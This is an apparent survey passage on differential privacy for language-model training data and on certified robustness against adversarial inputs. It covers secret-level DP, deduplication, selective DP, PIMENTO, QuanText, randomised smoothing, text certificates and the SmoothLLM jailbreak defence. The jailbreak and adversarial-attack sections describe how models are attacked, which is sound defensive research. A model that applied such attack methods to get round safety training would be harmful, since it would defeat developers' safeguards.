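The secret can be the unit if someone supplies a list. Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues (2025), in *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training*, consider a trading company that trains a coding assistant on its own software. Some teams' trading algorithms are secret even from other employees, so the assistant must not reproduce them for everyone. Before training, the company supplies three things:

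- a list of secrets
- a record of which training examples contain each secret
- a rule for what counts as changing only the secret in an example

Two datasets are then neighbours if they differ only in the information about one listed secret in the examples that contain it. If a file contains a secret algorithm, for instance, the guarantee can cover the algorithm without hiding which common software libraries the file uses.

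The guarantee is weaker than DP in some ways, because it limits an attacker's chance of reconstructing a secret but doesn't hide that the secret exists or which examples contain it. The company can choose a different level of protection for each secret. For example, if an attacker has at most a one-in-a-million chance of guessing an algorithm before using the assistant, the company could require that the chance be at most one in a thousand afterward.

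A secret that appears in many files normally needs more noise. The researchers therefore choose how often to use each file, so that no secret appears more often than its level of protection allows. In their experiments, this cut the noise about eightfold and the model's error on new data by about 7.5%, compared with using the whole dataset.

These results depend on an accurate list. Ganesh and colleagues say making this list is perhaps the hardest part of using their definition. User-level DP can often rely on account names, but deciding what is secret and which examples contain it is likely to be more subjective. They suggest looking at which files import a secret library and which employees have edited them. They did not test these ideas because researchers can't publish datasets that contain real secrets.

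Secret-level DP can therefore be defined in particular cases. Any fixed list of secrets, with labels for the examples, gives a valid neighbour relation, and the usual proofs can then apply. This works best when one organisation owns the data and knows what it wants to hide, such as trade secrets, passwords or patient record numbers. If the labels are wrong, the organisation can at least correct them and retrain the model.

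Nobody can supply a complete list of the secrets in text from the general public. Ana would have to tell the developer about her lymphoma for the developer to protect it, and millions of other people would have to disclose their own secrets. The list would itself be extremely sensitive. People would also disagree about what belongs on it, since Tom might think he was free to tell his sister about Ana's illness while Ana might not.

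In 2022, Brown and colleagues thought that linking Alice's custody battle to her divorce was beyond the algorithms of the time. Today's language models can often make such connections, so they could find many indirect references to a secret. But they can't determine from Bob's message whether Alice had agreed to let him share the news, or from Ana's email whether her mother has since found out.

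## Can the data or the definition be changed to fix the problem?

Even if nobody can list every secret in a collection of text, developers can change the text so that secrets recur less often, or change the neighbour relation to suit language better. Researchers have tried both. The easiest change is to delete repeated text before training.

### Removing repeated text

Repeating a text in the training data weakens its DP guarantee, because each copy counts as another unit, and makes models trained without DP far more likely to reproduce it. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) generated large amounts of text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often strings from the training data appeared in it. A string that occurred ten times in the training data was generated about 1,000 times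 as often as one that occurred once. A model that copied its training data at random would have generated it only ten times as often.

Such repetition is common. Duplicate pages had already been removed from the two web datasets in the study, but each dataset still contained millions of 400-character passages that occurred at least ten times. Quotations and advertisements, for instance, appear on many otherwise different pages.

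The researchers then compared two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one trained on an ordinary web dataset and the other on a version without exact repeats of 50 tokens or more. In a million samples from each, the first model reproduced 1,427,212 different 400-character training passages and the second 68,090, about a twentieth as many. Deduplication did not make the model worse at predicting text, and Kandpal and colleagues recommend it even for training with DP.

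Removing duplicates from the data can't prevent repeats that the training program itself creates. VaultGemma's program, for example, sampled some documents up to seven times. In the same study, doubling the number of passes through the data roughly tripled how often a model reproduced training text.

Deduplication also leaves one copy of everything. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021), the paper that introduced the two models, warns that the method does not remove bank passwords or medical records, which should never be in training data.

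### Near-copies and paraphrases

Kandpal and colleagues counted only exact copies. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much near-copies add to memorization. They generated artificial passages of 100 tokens, put each into a training set along with altered versions of it, and trained four small existing models further on this data. They ran membership inference on the original passages and worked out how many exact copies would have made the attack equally successful. If ten altered versions had the same effect as six exact copies, each altered version would count as 0.6 of an exact copy.

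| Altered version | Worth in exact copies |
|---|---|
| 10 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.60–0.65 |
| 50 of the 100 tokens replaced | 0.13–0.19 |
| One random token inserted between 20-token pieces | 0.83 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
| Paraphrase by Mistral 7B | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

The first two rows give the range for the four models, and the others come from GPT-Neo 1.3B alone.

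Shared wording mattered more than shared meaning. A version with ten random replacements was worth 0.54 of an exact copy, and choosing words that fitted the context raised this only to 0.65. Among the paraphrases, GPT-4o's had the largest effect, but they also kept more of the original wording than the others. Imperial College London's news article about the study, *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026), says that "partially modified or reworded" text can count nearly as much as exact copies. That is true of light edits but not of the paraphrases. Larger models trained from scratch might rely more on meaning, but the study did not test this.

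Common deduplication methods miss many near-copies. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a dataset of 627 billion tokens whose developers had already removed near-identical documents. They chose 100 passages that each occurred about 1,000 times. After scanning 5% of the data, they estimated that each passage also had about 4,000 near-copies within 14 edits. Deleting every version that shared 50 consecutive tokens with the original would still leave about 2,500 versions within 20 edits. These passages are repeated unusually often, and some come from templates, such as Wikipedia's articles on French communes. A typical private email would have far fewer near-copies.

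Paraphrases are even harder to remove. Suppose Ana writes "I have lymphoma" and Tom tells his sister that "Ana's cancer is treatable". A program that looks for matching strings would find almost nothing in common. Researchers have also proposed comparing embeddings, which can detect similar meanings, but the developer must decide how similar two texts have to be to count as duplicates. A threshold loose enough to match Tom's message with Ana's would probably also match thousands of messages about other people's cancer.

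The low scores for paraphrases are also weak evidence that Ana's diagnosis is protected, because Shilov and colleagues measured how well a model remembered the wording of a passage. A model could learn from several differently worded emails that Ana has lymphoma without being able to reproduce any of them.

### Protecting only the sensitive words

Standard DP-SGD adds noise to everything a model learns from a sequence, including harmless grammar. *Selective Differential Privacy for Language Modeling* (Shi, Cui and colleagues, 2021) proposes protecting only the sensitive tokens. A detector, called a policy function, marks these tokens, and two datasets are neighbours if they differ in the sensitive part of one record. Replacing "My ID is 123" with "My ID is 456" therefore produces a neighbouring dataset, but replacing "Hello there" with "Hi there" does not, so the guarantee doesn't hide which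 greeting someone used.

The training program updates the model normally on unmarked tokens and uses clipping and noise on marked ones. The original version was for recurrent networks, which carry a running summary of the text from one token to the next. The program adds noise to this summary too, because the summary could otherwise carry a secret into the unprotected steps.

The table compares perplexity (lower is better) under selective DP and standard DP. Within each row, the two methods have similar values of ε, between about 2.5 and 4.9.

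| Text and model | Marked as sensitive | Share of tokens | No DP | Selective DP | Standard DP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, recurrent network | Digits | 2.8% | 61.0 | 160.0 | 305.9 |
| Simulated customer service chats, recurrent network | Names, addresses and various numbers | 18.3% | 3.1 | 10.4 | 11.8 |
| Wikipedia, GPT-2 | Names, dates, places and similar items | 16.4% | 20.5 | 22.6 | 27.1 |
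| Wikipedia, GPT-2 | The same, plus subjects, objects and pronouns | 34.8% | 20.5 | 25.6 | 27.1 |

On Wikipedia, selective DP clearly gave better models, but the benefit for GPT-2 shrank when the detector marked more tokens. The values of ε are also less comparable than they look. Shi and colleagues argue that both values limit how much the sensitive tokens can leak, but for selective DP the limit applies only to tokens that the detector has marked.

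The digit detector would mark nothing in Ana's email. The name and date detector would probably mark "Tom", "Friday" and "Kowalczyk" but miss "lymphoma". The broadest detector should catch both "lymphoma", as the object of a sentence, and "chemotherapy", as a subject, but it marks over a third of ordinary text, private or not.

Shi and colleagues do not report error rates for their detectors. Their main tests made detection easy, since digits are simple to find and the customer service chats followed templates. In ordinary writing, even a low error rate matters if a secret recurs. Suppose a detector finds 99% of mentions and its errors are independent. If a secret is mentioned 20 times, there is an 18% chance that the detector misses at least one mention. If the detector finds only 95% of mentions, the chance is 64%.

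The researchers tested what happens after a miss by putting "My ID is 341752" into the training data and having the detector overlook the number. Once the models had learned the data well, they memorised the number under selective DP, as they did when the program masked all the digits it detected. At an intermediate stage of training, selective DP leaked less than masking. That is useful in practice, but the formal guarantee did not cover the missed number at any stage.

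Later work has extended the idea but still requires a detector. *Just Fine-tune Twice* (2022) adapts it to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The method fine-tunes a model on redacted text, then uses DP to fine-tune it on the original. The paper also develops ways to handle detectors that miss sensitive tokens. *Selective Metric Differential Privacy for Language Models* (Maratkhan, 2023) applies selective protection to scrambling, adding noise only to marked words.

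### Turning the text into a database

DP is easiest to apply to tables, so another approach is to convert the text into tables first. Sadia, Chen and Roy Chowdhury (2026), in *PIMENTO*, built a system of this kind for organisations that want to answer statistical questions about private documents. In a hospital, it would work as follows:

1. **Extract the facts.** An existing program turns doctors' notes and other documents into a database with tables of patients, visits and prescriptions.
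2. **Translate the privacy policy.** A language model converts the written policy into database rules about who may give which information to whom, for what purpose and under what conditions, as in contextual integrity. The system checks the rules for gaps and contradictions. It also checks whether permitted information would reveal something prohibited, as a diagnosis can reveal HIV status.
3. **Translate the question.** A language model turns an analyst's question into a database query and searches for a version that needs little noise.
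4. **Answer.** Depending on the setting, the system gives exact answers from information the analyst may see, adds noise to a count, or combines the two.

In the third step, several correct queries may need very different amounts of noise. For example, a query that counts the patients prescribed a drug by cardiologists could link each cardiologist to hundreds of prescriptions, or each visit to a few medication orders. The hospital's data determine which query needs less noise, so choosing between them could itself leak information. PIMENTO therefore tests the options on a synthetic copy of the database made with DP. In the experiments, making this copy used ε = 1.6 and each answer added ε = 1. If a hospital reused the copy for ten questions, the total would be 11.6 under the simplest composition rule.

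Sadia and colleagues also define "contextual differential privacy", which uses the policy to reduce the noise. Let A(D) be the information in database D that the policy allows a particular analyst to see. Two databases D and D′ are contextual neighbours if they are ordinary neighbours and A(D) = A(D′). The usual DP inequality has to hold only for these pairs, so the noise doesn't have to hide what the analyst is already allowed to see.

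Suppose removing a patient's record would change an answer by 10, 6 or 2, depending on which of three patients is removed. If the analyst may see the first two patients' records, only the third of these records can differ between neighbouring databases, so the largest effect of a removal falls from 10 to 2. But adding a new patient might change the answer by 12, and the noise has to hide that too unless the database's structure rules it out. When the researchers authorised access to 90% of the main records, the average noise fell by 56%, 40% and 11% on three datasets. They had to create these cases artificially because the policies in their tests did not produce suitable ones.

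This protection applies to one analyst and one purpose. If the analyst forwards the answer to a colleague with fewer permissions, the noise may be too small to hide the information that only the analyst was allowed to see.

With the best of three language models, PIMENTO found a correct query that needed the least noise for 75.3% of questions, compared with 59.9% for the best alternative. It found a correct query, regardless of how much noise it needed, for 81.8%. A wrong query gives a misleading answer but doesn't necessarily break DP, because the system still adds the noise that query requires.

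Errors in translating the policy are a greater threat to privacy. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's translations that were right with the share of required translations it found. It also gives the share of answers that revealed prohibited information.

| Policy area | F1 for translation | Leaks: language model told to follow the policy | Leaks: PIMENTO | Leaks: PIMENTO with correct rules |
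|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 68.0% | 18.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Consumer privacy | 71.2% | 52.3% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Children's privacy | 89.7% | 44.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% |

Giving the rules to database software clearly worked better than asking a language model to judge each answer. Healthcare had the worst translations but no leaks, perhaps because the system withholds information when a permission is missing. With only 150 test cases in each area, though, a true leak rate of up to about 2% could have produced no leaks.

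The proof that PIMENTO follows the policy assumes that the language model has translated that policy faithfully. The DP guarantee likewise applies only once the database has been built. Sadia and colleagues cite performance of over 95% for existing extraction software, but a small error can still separate a fact from the person it concerns. If a note about Ana's brother mentions "a sister with lymphoma", the software has to recognise that the sister is Ana. Otherwise, deleting Ana's rows would leave her diagnosis in her brother's.

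The database also needs a privacy unit. In PIMENTO's definition, neighbouring databases differ by one row in a private table. If each visit has its own row, the guarantee again covers a visit, not a patient. The DP settings only answer counting questions, so they can't replace private training for a chatbot or a translation model.

### Hiding a fact about the whole dataset

Some secrets concern a whole dataset. A clinic might want to share anonymised conversations without revealing what proportion of its patients have a mental disorder. Record-level DP helps little here, because it is designed to allow accurate statistics about groups. In a set of 600 conversations, replacing one changes the proportion by at most 0.17 percentage points. To hide whether the proportion is 30% or 50%, the guarantee would have to cover 120 replacements, which raises ε from 1 to 120.

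*QuanText* (Wang, Lin and Fanti, 2026) instead changes the proportion before release. The data holder names the secret and the attributes that the released text should roughly preserve, such as topic and sentiment. QuanText creates alternative distributions of these attributes and randomly picks one of those closest to the real distribution. A language model then rewrites the texts to match it, reusing relevant phrases from the originals. Related attributes have to change too, because otherwise an attacker could, for example, estimate the proportion of patients with diabetes from the patients' ages.

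The guarantee limits how much the release can multiply an attacker's chance of guessing the secret proportion. With a single attribute, the chance can grow by a factor of at most γ/k, where γ is the number of alternatives and k is the number of close ones from which the program picks. If γ/k = 4, a one-in-10,000 chance can rise to at most four in 10,000.

With several related attributes, the program makes several such choices, and their factors multiply. One test used tweets on five topics and preserved their topic, stance and sentiment. This required 11 choices (one for the topics, five for stance and five for sentiment), so the factor was (γ/k)¹¹. Even at γ/k = 2, the strictest setting in the experiments, the factor is 2,048, which could raise an attacker's one-in-10,000 chance to about 20%. At γ/k = 3, the factor is 177,147, so the formula sets no limit for that attacker.

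The proof also assumes that the language model rewrites every text as instructed. The bound includes another factor for clues in the writing style, which Wang and colleagues say is difficult to estimate. They therefore tested the method against an attack in which a language model labels each released text and calculates the proportion. On the tweets, reducing γ/k from 12 to 2 increased the attacker's average error from about 1 to 10 percentage points, while a combined score for text quality fell from 0.85 to 0.77. The attacker's error stayed low for synthetic text made with record-level DP at ε = 1 to 4. QuanText therefore worked much better against this attack, though a stronger attack might recover more.

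The data holder has to know in advance which proportion is secret. QuanText also gives no guarantee for individuals, and an unusual phrase from Ana's consultation could survive the rewriting. Rewriting can even reverse what someone said. In one of the paper's examples, a positive tweet about climate change becomes a negative one.

### Training only on text meant for the public

Brown and colleagues propose training general-purpose models only on text that people intended for the public, which would avoid many of these problems. Repeating a text does not breach its author's confidence if the author wanted everyone to be able to read it. A developer who leaves out private messages also doesn't need to find the secrets in them. The developer would exclude Ana's email, Tom's reply and his message to his sister, however they described her illness.

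Developers can see whether a text is accessible but often can't see who it was meant for, as with the contact details on GitHub. Shilov and colleagues point out that even text licensed from news or academic publishers may contain sensitive or legally protected information.

The person who wrote a text and the person it describes may also have different intentions for it. If Tom asks for advice about Ana's lymphoma on an open forum, he may want everyone to read his post, while Ana would want nobody to. The developer would have to decide whose intention counts, and following Ana's would again require finding every text about her.

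A strict rule would also exclude some of the most useful data. Developers train specialised models on health records and conversations, and Maratkhan noted in 2023 that OpenAI used ChatGPT conversations for training unless users opted out. A hospital that needs its own model could take one trained on public text and fine-tune it on patient records with DP. It would still have to choose a privacy unit, but it would know whose file each record came from.

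## Does certified robustness depend on a contestable definition too?

Certified robustness protects a model's answers rather than its training data. Researchers developed it to deal with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. A spam filter may catch a message but let it through once the sender changes a few words, and small changes to a photograph's pixels can make an image classifier mislabel it.

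Many defences train the model on such examples. This helps against known attacks but may fail against a new one. A robustness certificate is a proof that covers every attack of a stated kind. Let f be a classifier, a model that assigns each input to a class, and let S(x) be the perturbation set, a chosen set of altered versions of the input x. The certificate guarantees that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x).

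For images, S(x) usually contains everything within a certain distance of x. The certificate doesn't guarantee that f(x) is right, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at the stated distance.

### Randomised smoothing

No program can check every altered image one by one, so for large networks researchers often use randomised smoothing. A program makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, and runs the classifier on each copy. The smoothed classifier returns the most common answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out how far an attacker can move the input without changing that answer.

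Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy falls into the most common class, A, and let p_B be the probability for the runner-up, B. An attacker who moves the input by a distance r also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. Only the position along the direction of this move matters. Before the attack, that position follows a standard bell curve when measured from the original input in units of σ. Φ(t) is the share of the curve below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

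In the worst case, the classifier answers A only for the copies that lie furthest back, at positions below Φ⁻¹(p_A), because these positions lose the most probability when the cloud moves forward. The probability of A then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ). The worst case for B is that it occupies the positions furthest forward, which raises its probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). A is certain to stay ahead as long as

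Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ > Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ.

Solving for r gives the certified radius:

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two inverse values are about 1.28 and −1.28, so R is about 0.64. If the attacker moves the input by 0.3, the probability of A falls from 90% to 75% at worst. If the attacker moves it by 0.64, the probability can fall to 50%, so the guarantee stops there.

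Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. In a 28-by-28-pixel image with brightness from 0 to 1, an attacker limited to a radius of 0.64 can change one pixel by 0.64, or all 784 pixels by about 0.023 each.

In practice, the program has to estimate p_A. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) describes the usual procedure, which runs the classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of the input and calculates a cautious lower estimate of p_A. If that estimate is 50% or less, the program abstains. The chance of issuing a false certificate is 0.1%. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the lower estimate is only about 99.993%, so with σ = 0.5 the radius cannot exceed about 1.9.

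Cohen and colleagues also proved that their formula can't be improved without knowing more about the classifier than p_A and p_B. With Gaussian noise, the changes a proof can cover form exactly a ball around the input. The noise therefore determines the shape of the perturbation set, and that shape may not suit the task.

### The perturbation set and the privacy unit

An earlier certificate came directly from differential privacy. Mathias Lecuyer and colleagues, in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), treated an image as the dataset and a small change to its pixels as the difference between neighbouring datasets. Their system, PixelDP, adds noise inside the network so that the network's output satisfies the DP inequality for every permitted change.

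Suppose δ = 0 and the network gives each class an average score between 0 and 1. A permitted change can at worst divide the top score by e^ε and multiply the runner-up's score by e^ε. The answer is therefore certified to stay the same if the top score is more than e^(2ε) times the runner-up's. At ε = 1 this factor is about 7.4, so scores of 0.9 and 0.1, whose ratio is 9, meet the condition.

In both fields, someone has to make a choice before the proof can begin:

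| | Differential privacy | Certified robustness |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof compares | Two datasets | Two inputs |
| What someone has to choose | The privacy unit | The perturbation set |
| What stays the same, or nearly so | The probabilities of the results | The predicted class |
| What the proof can't establish | That the unit contains the whole secret | That the altered inputs still have the same correct answer |

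A robustness guarantee can also be perfect but useless, like DP with ε = 0 and δ = 0. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) points out that a classifier that gives every input the same answer is perfectly robust, since changing the input can't change the answer.

### When a permitted change alters the digit

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, to test how much the choice of perturbation set matters. Other researchers had built a digit classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% when the brightness of every pixel can change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

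Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes within this limit that would turn one digit into another. Their program took a test image and searched the training data for the closest image of a different digit, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then changed each pixel to match that image as closely as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand in an image editor.

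Forty people then labelled a mixture of original and altered images. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the labels agreed on a new digit.

| How the image was altered | Largest change per pixel | Share in which people saw a new digit |
|---|---|---|
| Automatically | 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| Automatically | 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand | 0.4 | 88% |

People had little trouble with the originals, agreeing unanimously on 98 out of 100.

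The certified classifier gave 96% of the automatically altered images their original label, roughly what one would expect from its certificate. But its labels matched people's on only about 60% of those images (the paper gives both 60% and 63%). On the images altered by hand, they matched on 12%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

The proof behind the certificate was correct, but the certificate can still guarantee a mistake. If a permitted change turns an image of a 3 into a 5, a classifier with a certificate for the original image must still answer 3.

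Other defences had the same problem. At the 0.4 limit, when people saw a new digit in an automatically altered image, an ordinary classifier matched their label 51% of the time. Binary-ABS, a classifier that had done well in standard robustness tests at this limit, matched it 8% of the time. Even classifiers that resisted only very small changes, below 0.1, missed more of the new digits than the ordinary one.

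A limit of 0.4 is generous. A black pixel and a white pixel can end up only 0.2 apart, and at 0.5 every image could turn into the same uniform grey. At a smaller limit of 0.3, people still saw a new digit in about a quarter of the altered images. Lowering the limit also excludes more changes that people would consider harmless.

The experiment covered only handwritten digits, since these were the only images for which anyone had achieved strong robustness. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same conflict in photographs. In one of their examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changes a photograph by the same distance as adding random noise that people can't see. A classifier's label should change for the pineapple and stay the same for the noise, but any radius large enough to cover the noise also covers the pineapple.

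### Could a better distance solve this?

Ideally, the distance would match human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if, for any image x, every image with the same correct label is closer to x than every image with a different label. They proved that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. The proof runs in both directions:

- **From a distance to a classifier.** Store one labelled example of each digit. To classify a new image, find the closest of the ten examples and return its label. If the new image is a 3, the stored 3 must be closer than the other nine, so the answer is always right.
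- **From a classifier to a distance.** Let the distance between two images be 0 if the perfect classifier gives them the same label, and 1 if it doesn't. This distance is aligned.

Anyone who could define the ideal perturbation set could therefore already classify every image correctly and would not need a certificate. Secret-level DP is similarly circular, because a program that could find every trace of Ana's lymphoma would already have solved most of the problem.

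The lemma is proved, though, while Brown and colleagues' case against secret-level DP rests on examples. The lemma also concerns only a perfect distance, and a certificate can be useful without one. Every change in the set must be harmless, but the set can leave out many other harmless changes. For a given image, any radius smaller than the distance to the nearest image that people would label differently meets this condition. That distance varies from image to image and someone has to judge it, but a developer can pick a cautious radius. An attacker could still use harmless changes outside the set, such as moving the digit a few pixels to the left.

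### Certificates for text

Gaussian noise makes sense for pixels but not for words, so text certificates use other perturbation sets:

- **Substitution lists.** Each word has a list of permitted replacements, usually synonyms. The set contains every text that these replacements can produce.
- **Word-count distance.** Up to d words can change into any other words, but the number of words stays the same.
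- **Edit distance.** Up to d edits are allowed, each of which inserts, deletes or replaces a word.

Substitution lists come closest to preserving meaning, but someone has to decide which words are synonyms. "Competition" can replace "race" when the subject is running but not in "the human race". *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) combined human ratings with a statistical analysis and concluded that between 96% and 99% of the attacks it studied did not preserve meaning. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) reports that earlier human evaluations had found that most such attacks did preserve it. Researchers can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether substitutions preserve meaning even when they ask people directly.

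Chen and colleagues also found a textual counterpart to the altered digits. They trained the language model BERT on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. One version used SAFER, a certified training method that randomly replaces words with others from their substitution lists. The researchers then attacked the models with synonyms and antonyms. A synonym attack succeeds if it changes the model's answer. An antonym attack replaces one word with its opposite, which usually changes the correct answer, and succeeds if the model's answer stays the same.

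| Training | Accuracy | Successful synonym attacks | Successful antonym attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.0% | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| Certified (SAFER) | 83.8% | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| Balanced | 84.7% | 25.7% | 34.3% |

Certified training made the model better at ignoring synonym substitutions but worse at detecting antonym substitutions. Chen and colleagues' "balanced" method trains the model to keep synonyms close together and antonyms apart. It greatly reduced the antonym problem but gave weaker protection against synonym attacks.

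The evidence for the antonyms is less direct than for the digits, which changed within the certified limit, because the antonyms came from a separate dictionary and may not have been on SAFER's lists. The experiment shows that the training had the side effect of making the model less sensitive to changes in general.

### How many edits can a certificate cover?

Edit distance doesn't require a list of synonyms. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) certifies robustness to edits by deleting words at random. It makes thousands of shortened copies of a text, classifies each, and returns the most common answer.

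A simple case shows why this works. Suppose the program deletes each word with a probability of 90%, and an attacker replaces one word. In 90% of the copies that word disappears, and what remains is the same as for the original text. The probability of any answer can therefore change by at most 10 percentage points. If the attacker replaces r words, all of them disappear together with probability 0.9^r, so an answer with probability p keeps a probability of at least

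p − (1 − 0.9^r).

Even if every copy of the original gave the same answer, this limit would fall below 50% at seven replacements. To cover more replacements, the program has to delete a larger share of the words. AdaptDel therefore deletes a larger share of longer texts, which can usually lose more words and still be classifiable. The table compares AdaptDel with an ordinary model. Texts that AdaptDel misclassified count as having no certified edits.

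| Task | Average length in words | Accuracy, ordinary model | Accuracy, AdaptDel | Average certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, one to five stars | 134 | 69.3% | 57.0% | 1.0 |
| IMDB film reviews, positive or negative | 231 | 93.5% | 88.0% | 2.9 |
| Unreliable news articles | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9% | 5.7 |
| Spam emails | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 6.3 |

A version that tunes the deletion rate more closely raised the average to 10.7 edits for news and 12.4 for spam. But for at least half of the Yelp reviews, the program could not certify even one edit, so certified accuracy at one edit was at most 50%.

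Huang and colleagues also count the texts that each certificate covers, which is about 590 trillion for the median IMDB review. This count makes the protection seem broader than it is, because an edit can put any word anywhere, so nearly all of these texts are nonsense that no attacker would send.

Certificates for larger language models cover similar numbers of words. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certified GPT-3.5, measuring distance by the number of changed words. The program hides some of the words, fills the gaps with synonyms, discards versions whose meaning seems to have drifted, and takes a majority vote of the model's answers to the rest. On average it certified 3.51 changed words for news articles, 1.58 for sentences from film reviews and 1.16 for school mathematics problems. The formula for the radius includes a factor for how stable the model's answers are once the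 gaps are filled, so the proof itself relies on an assumption about meaning.

### One "not" and a full paraphrase

Neither word-count distance nor edit distance measures meaning, as two sentences from Ana's email show:

| Original | Altered | Word edits | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| I will miss the wedding | I will not miss the wedding | 1 | Reversed |
| I have lymphoma | The doctors found cancer in my lymph nodes | 8 | Almost the same |

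A certificate for one edit covers inserting "not", which reverses a sentence's meaning, but even a certificate for seven edits can miss a paraphrase that keeps the meaning. Word-count distance excludes the inserted "not" because it changes the sentence's length, but it still allows replacing "will" with "won't", which has the same effect.

Deletion makes this worse for short texts. If the program deletes 90% of words, it also deletes the added "not" from 90% of the copies, so most of the votes come from copies without it. Ignoring the "not" may be right for a long film review, since other sentences usually make the reviewer's opinion clear. But in a mathematics problem, changing one word can change the correct answer. If a certificate covers any change to one word, it guarantees that the model will give the same answer when someone changes "three apples" to "five apples".

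Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning. Tran (2026) tested this connection in *perturber*, building a tool that makes supposedly harmless changes to text and having the language model Llama 3.3 70B compare 313 pairs of original and altered texts. The model judged the meaning to be the same in all the pairs with formatting changes, but in only 74% of those with word-level changes such as typos, synonyms and dropped words. The correlation between edit distance and judged sameness of meaning was −0.37, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The test was small and no people judged the pairs, but it suggests that edit distance is a poor guide to meaning even when the edits are meant to be harmless.

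### SmoothLLM's assumption

For chatbots, the main concern is often jailbreaks, prompts designed to get answers that the developer trained the model to refuse. SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and collects the model's responses. If most are refusals or otherwise safe, it returns one of those.

SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least k characters of the text the attacker added have changed, rather than covering every prompt within some distance. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two 7-billion-parameter models. The attacks' success rate fell gradually as more characters changed but did not drop to zero.

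Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore assume only that an attack fails with a probability of at least 1 − ε after k changes. This ε is a measured rate of successful attacks and is unrelated to the ε of differential privacy. The rest of the certificate is a calculation about majority votes. For example, if each altered copy has a 70% chance of getting a safe response, the probability that at least five out of ten copies get one is about 95%.

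The new assumption is more realistic, but it makes the certificate depend on experiments with known attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra note that their measurements may not carry over to other attacks and models. They also assume that attackers don't adapt to the defence, and they leave reworded prompts to future work. A new kind of jailbreak could have a higher ε. The certificate therefore loses much of a proof's advantage over an ordinary test.

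### Why a declared set can still be useful

None of these problems makes a certificate false. Within its perturbation set, a certificate for PixelDP or AdaptDel covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, a guarantee that tests against known attacks can't provide. Lecuyer and colleagues point out that even much better attacks within the set can't push PixelDP's accuracy below the certified level.

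The set may also match a real threat. A spammer who wants to keep a message readable can change only a limited number of words, and adding "not" to an advertisement rarely stops it from being spam. Edit distance suits spam detection much better than it suits mathematics problems.

The method can help outside the certified set too. Huang and colleagues used programs that search for harmful edits to attack AdaptDel and FreeLB, an uncertified defence, on 200 texts from each collection. The table gives accuracy on IMDB reviews before and after three of the attacks.

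| Attack | AdaptDel | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack (replaces words) | 86.5% → 57.5% | 94.0% → 6.0% |
| TextFooler (replaces words) | 86.0% → 48.5% | 94.0% → 10.0% |
| BAE-I (inserts and changes words) | 86.0% → 66.0% | 94.0% → 73.0% |

AdaptDel did far better against the two attacks that replace words, though FreeLB did better against BAE-I. The attacks were not limited to three edits, so AdaptDel's certificate may not cover some of its success. Similarly, models trained with DP have leaked less in experiments than the formal limit allows.

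A declared set also makes the contestable part visible. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, verifies computations but does not try to verify that their results are true of the world. A developer supplies a finite list of rewordings of a query, and a proof checker confirms a limit on how far they move the query's embedding. The claim that the rewordings mean the same thing is a named assumption, which anyone can inspect and reject.

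Such a check can also reveal where a method doesn't work. Koomullil compared harmless rewordings with edits that changed the meaning. For long paragraphs, the edits moved the embedding further than the rewordings did in 98% to 100% of cases, as they should. For short queries designed to be difficult, they did so in only 20% to 30%. A developer who sees this result knows not to rely on the certificate for short queries.

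A finite list has the same weakness as a company's list of trade secrets for private training, because the guarantee doesn't cover anything the list leaves out. But a developer who learns of a harmful rewording can add it and run the check again.

### Where the comparison with privacy breaks down

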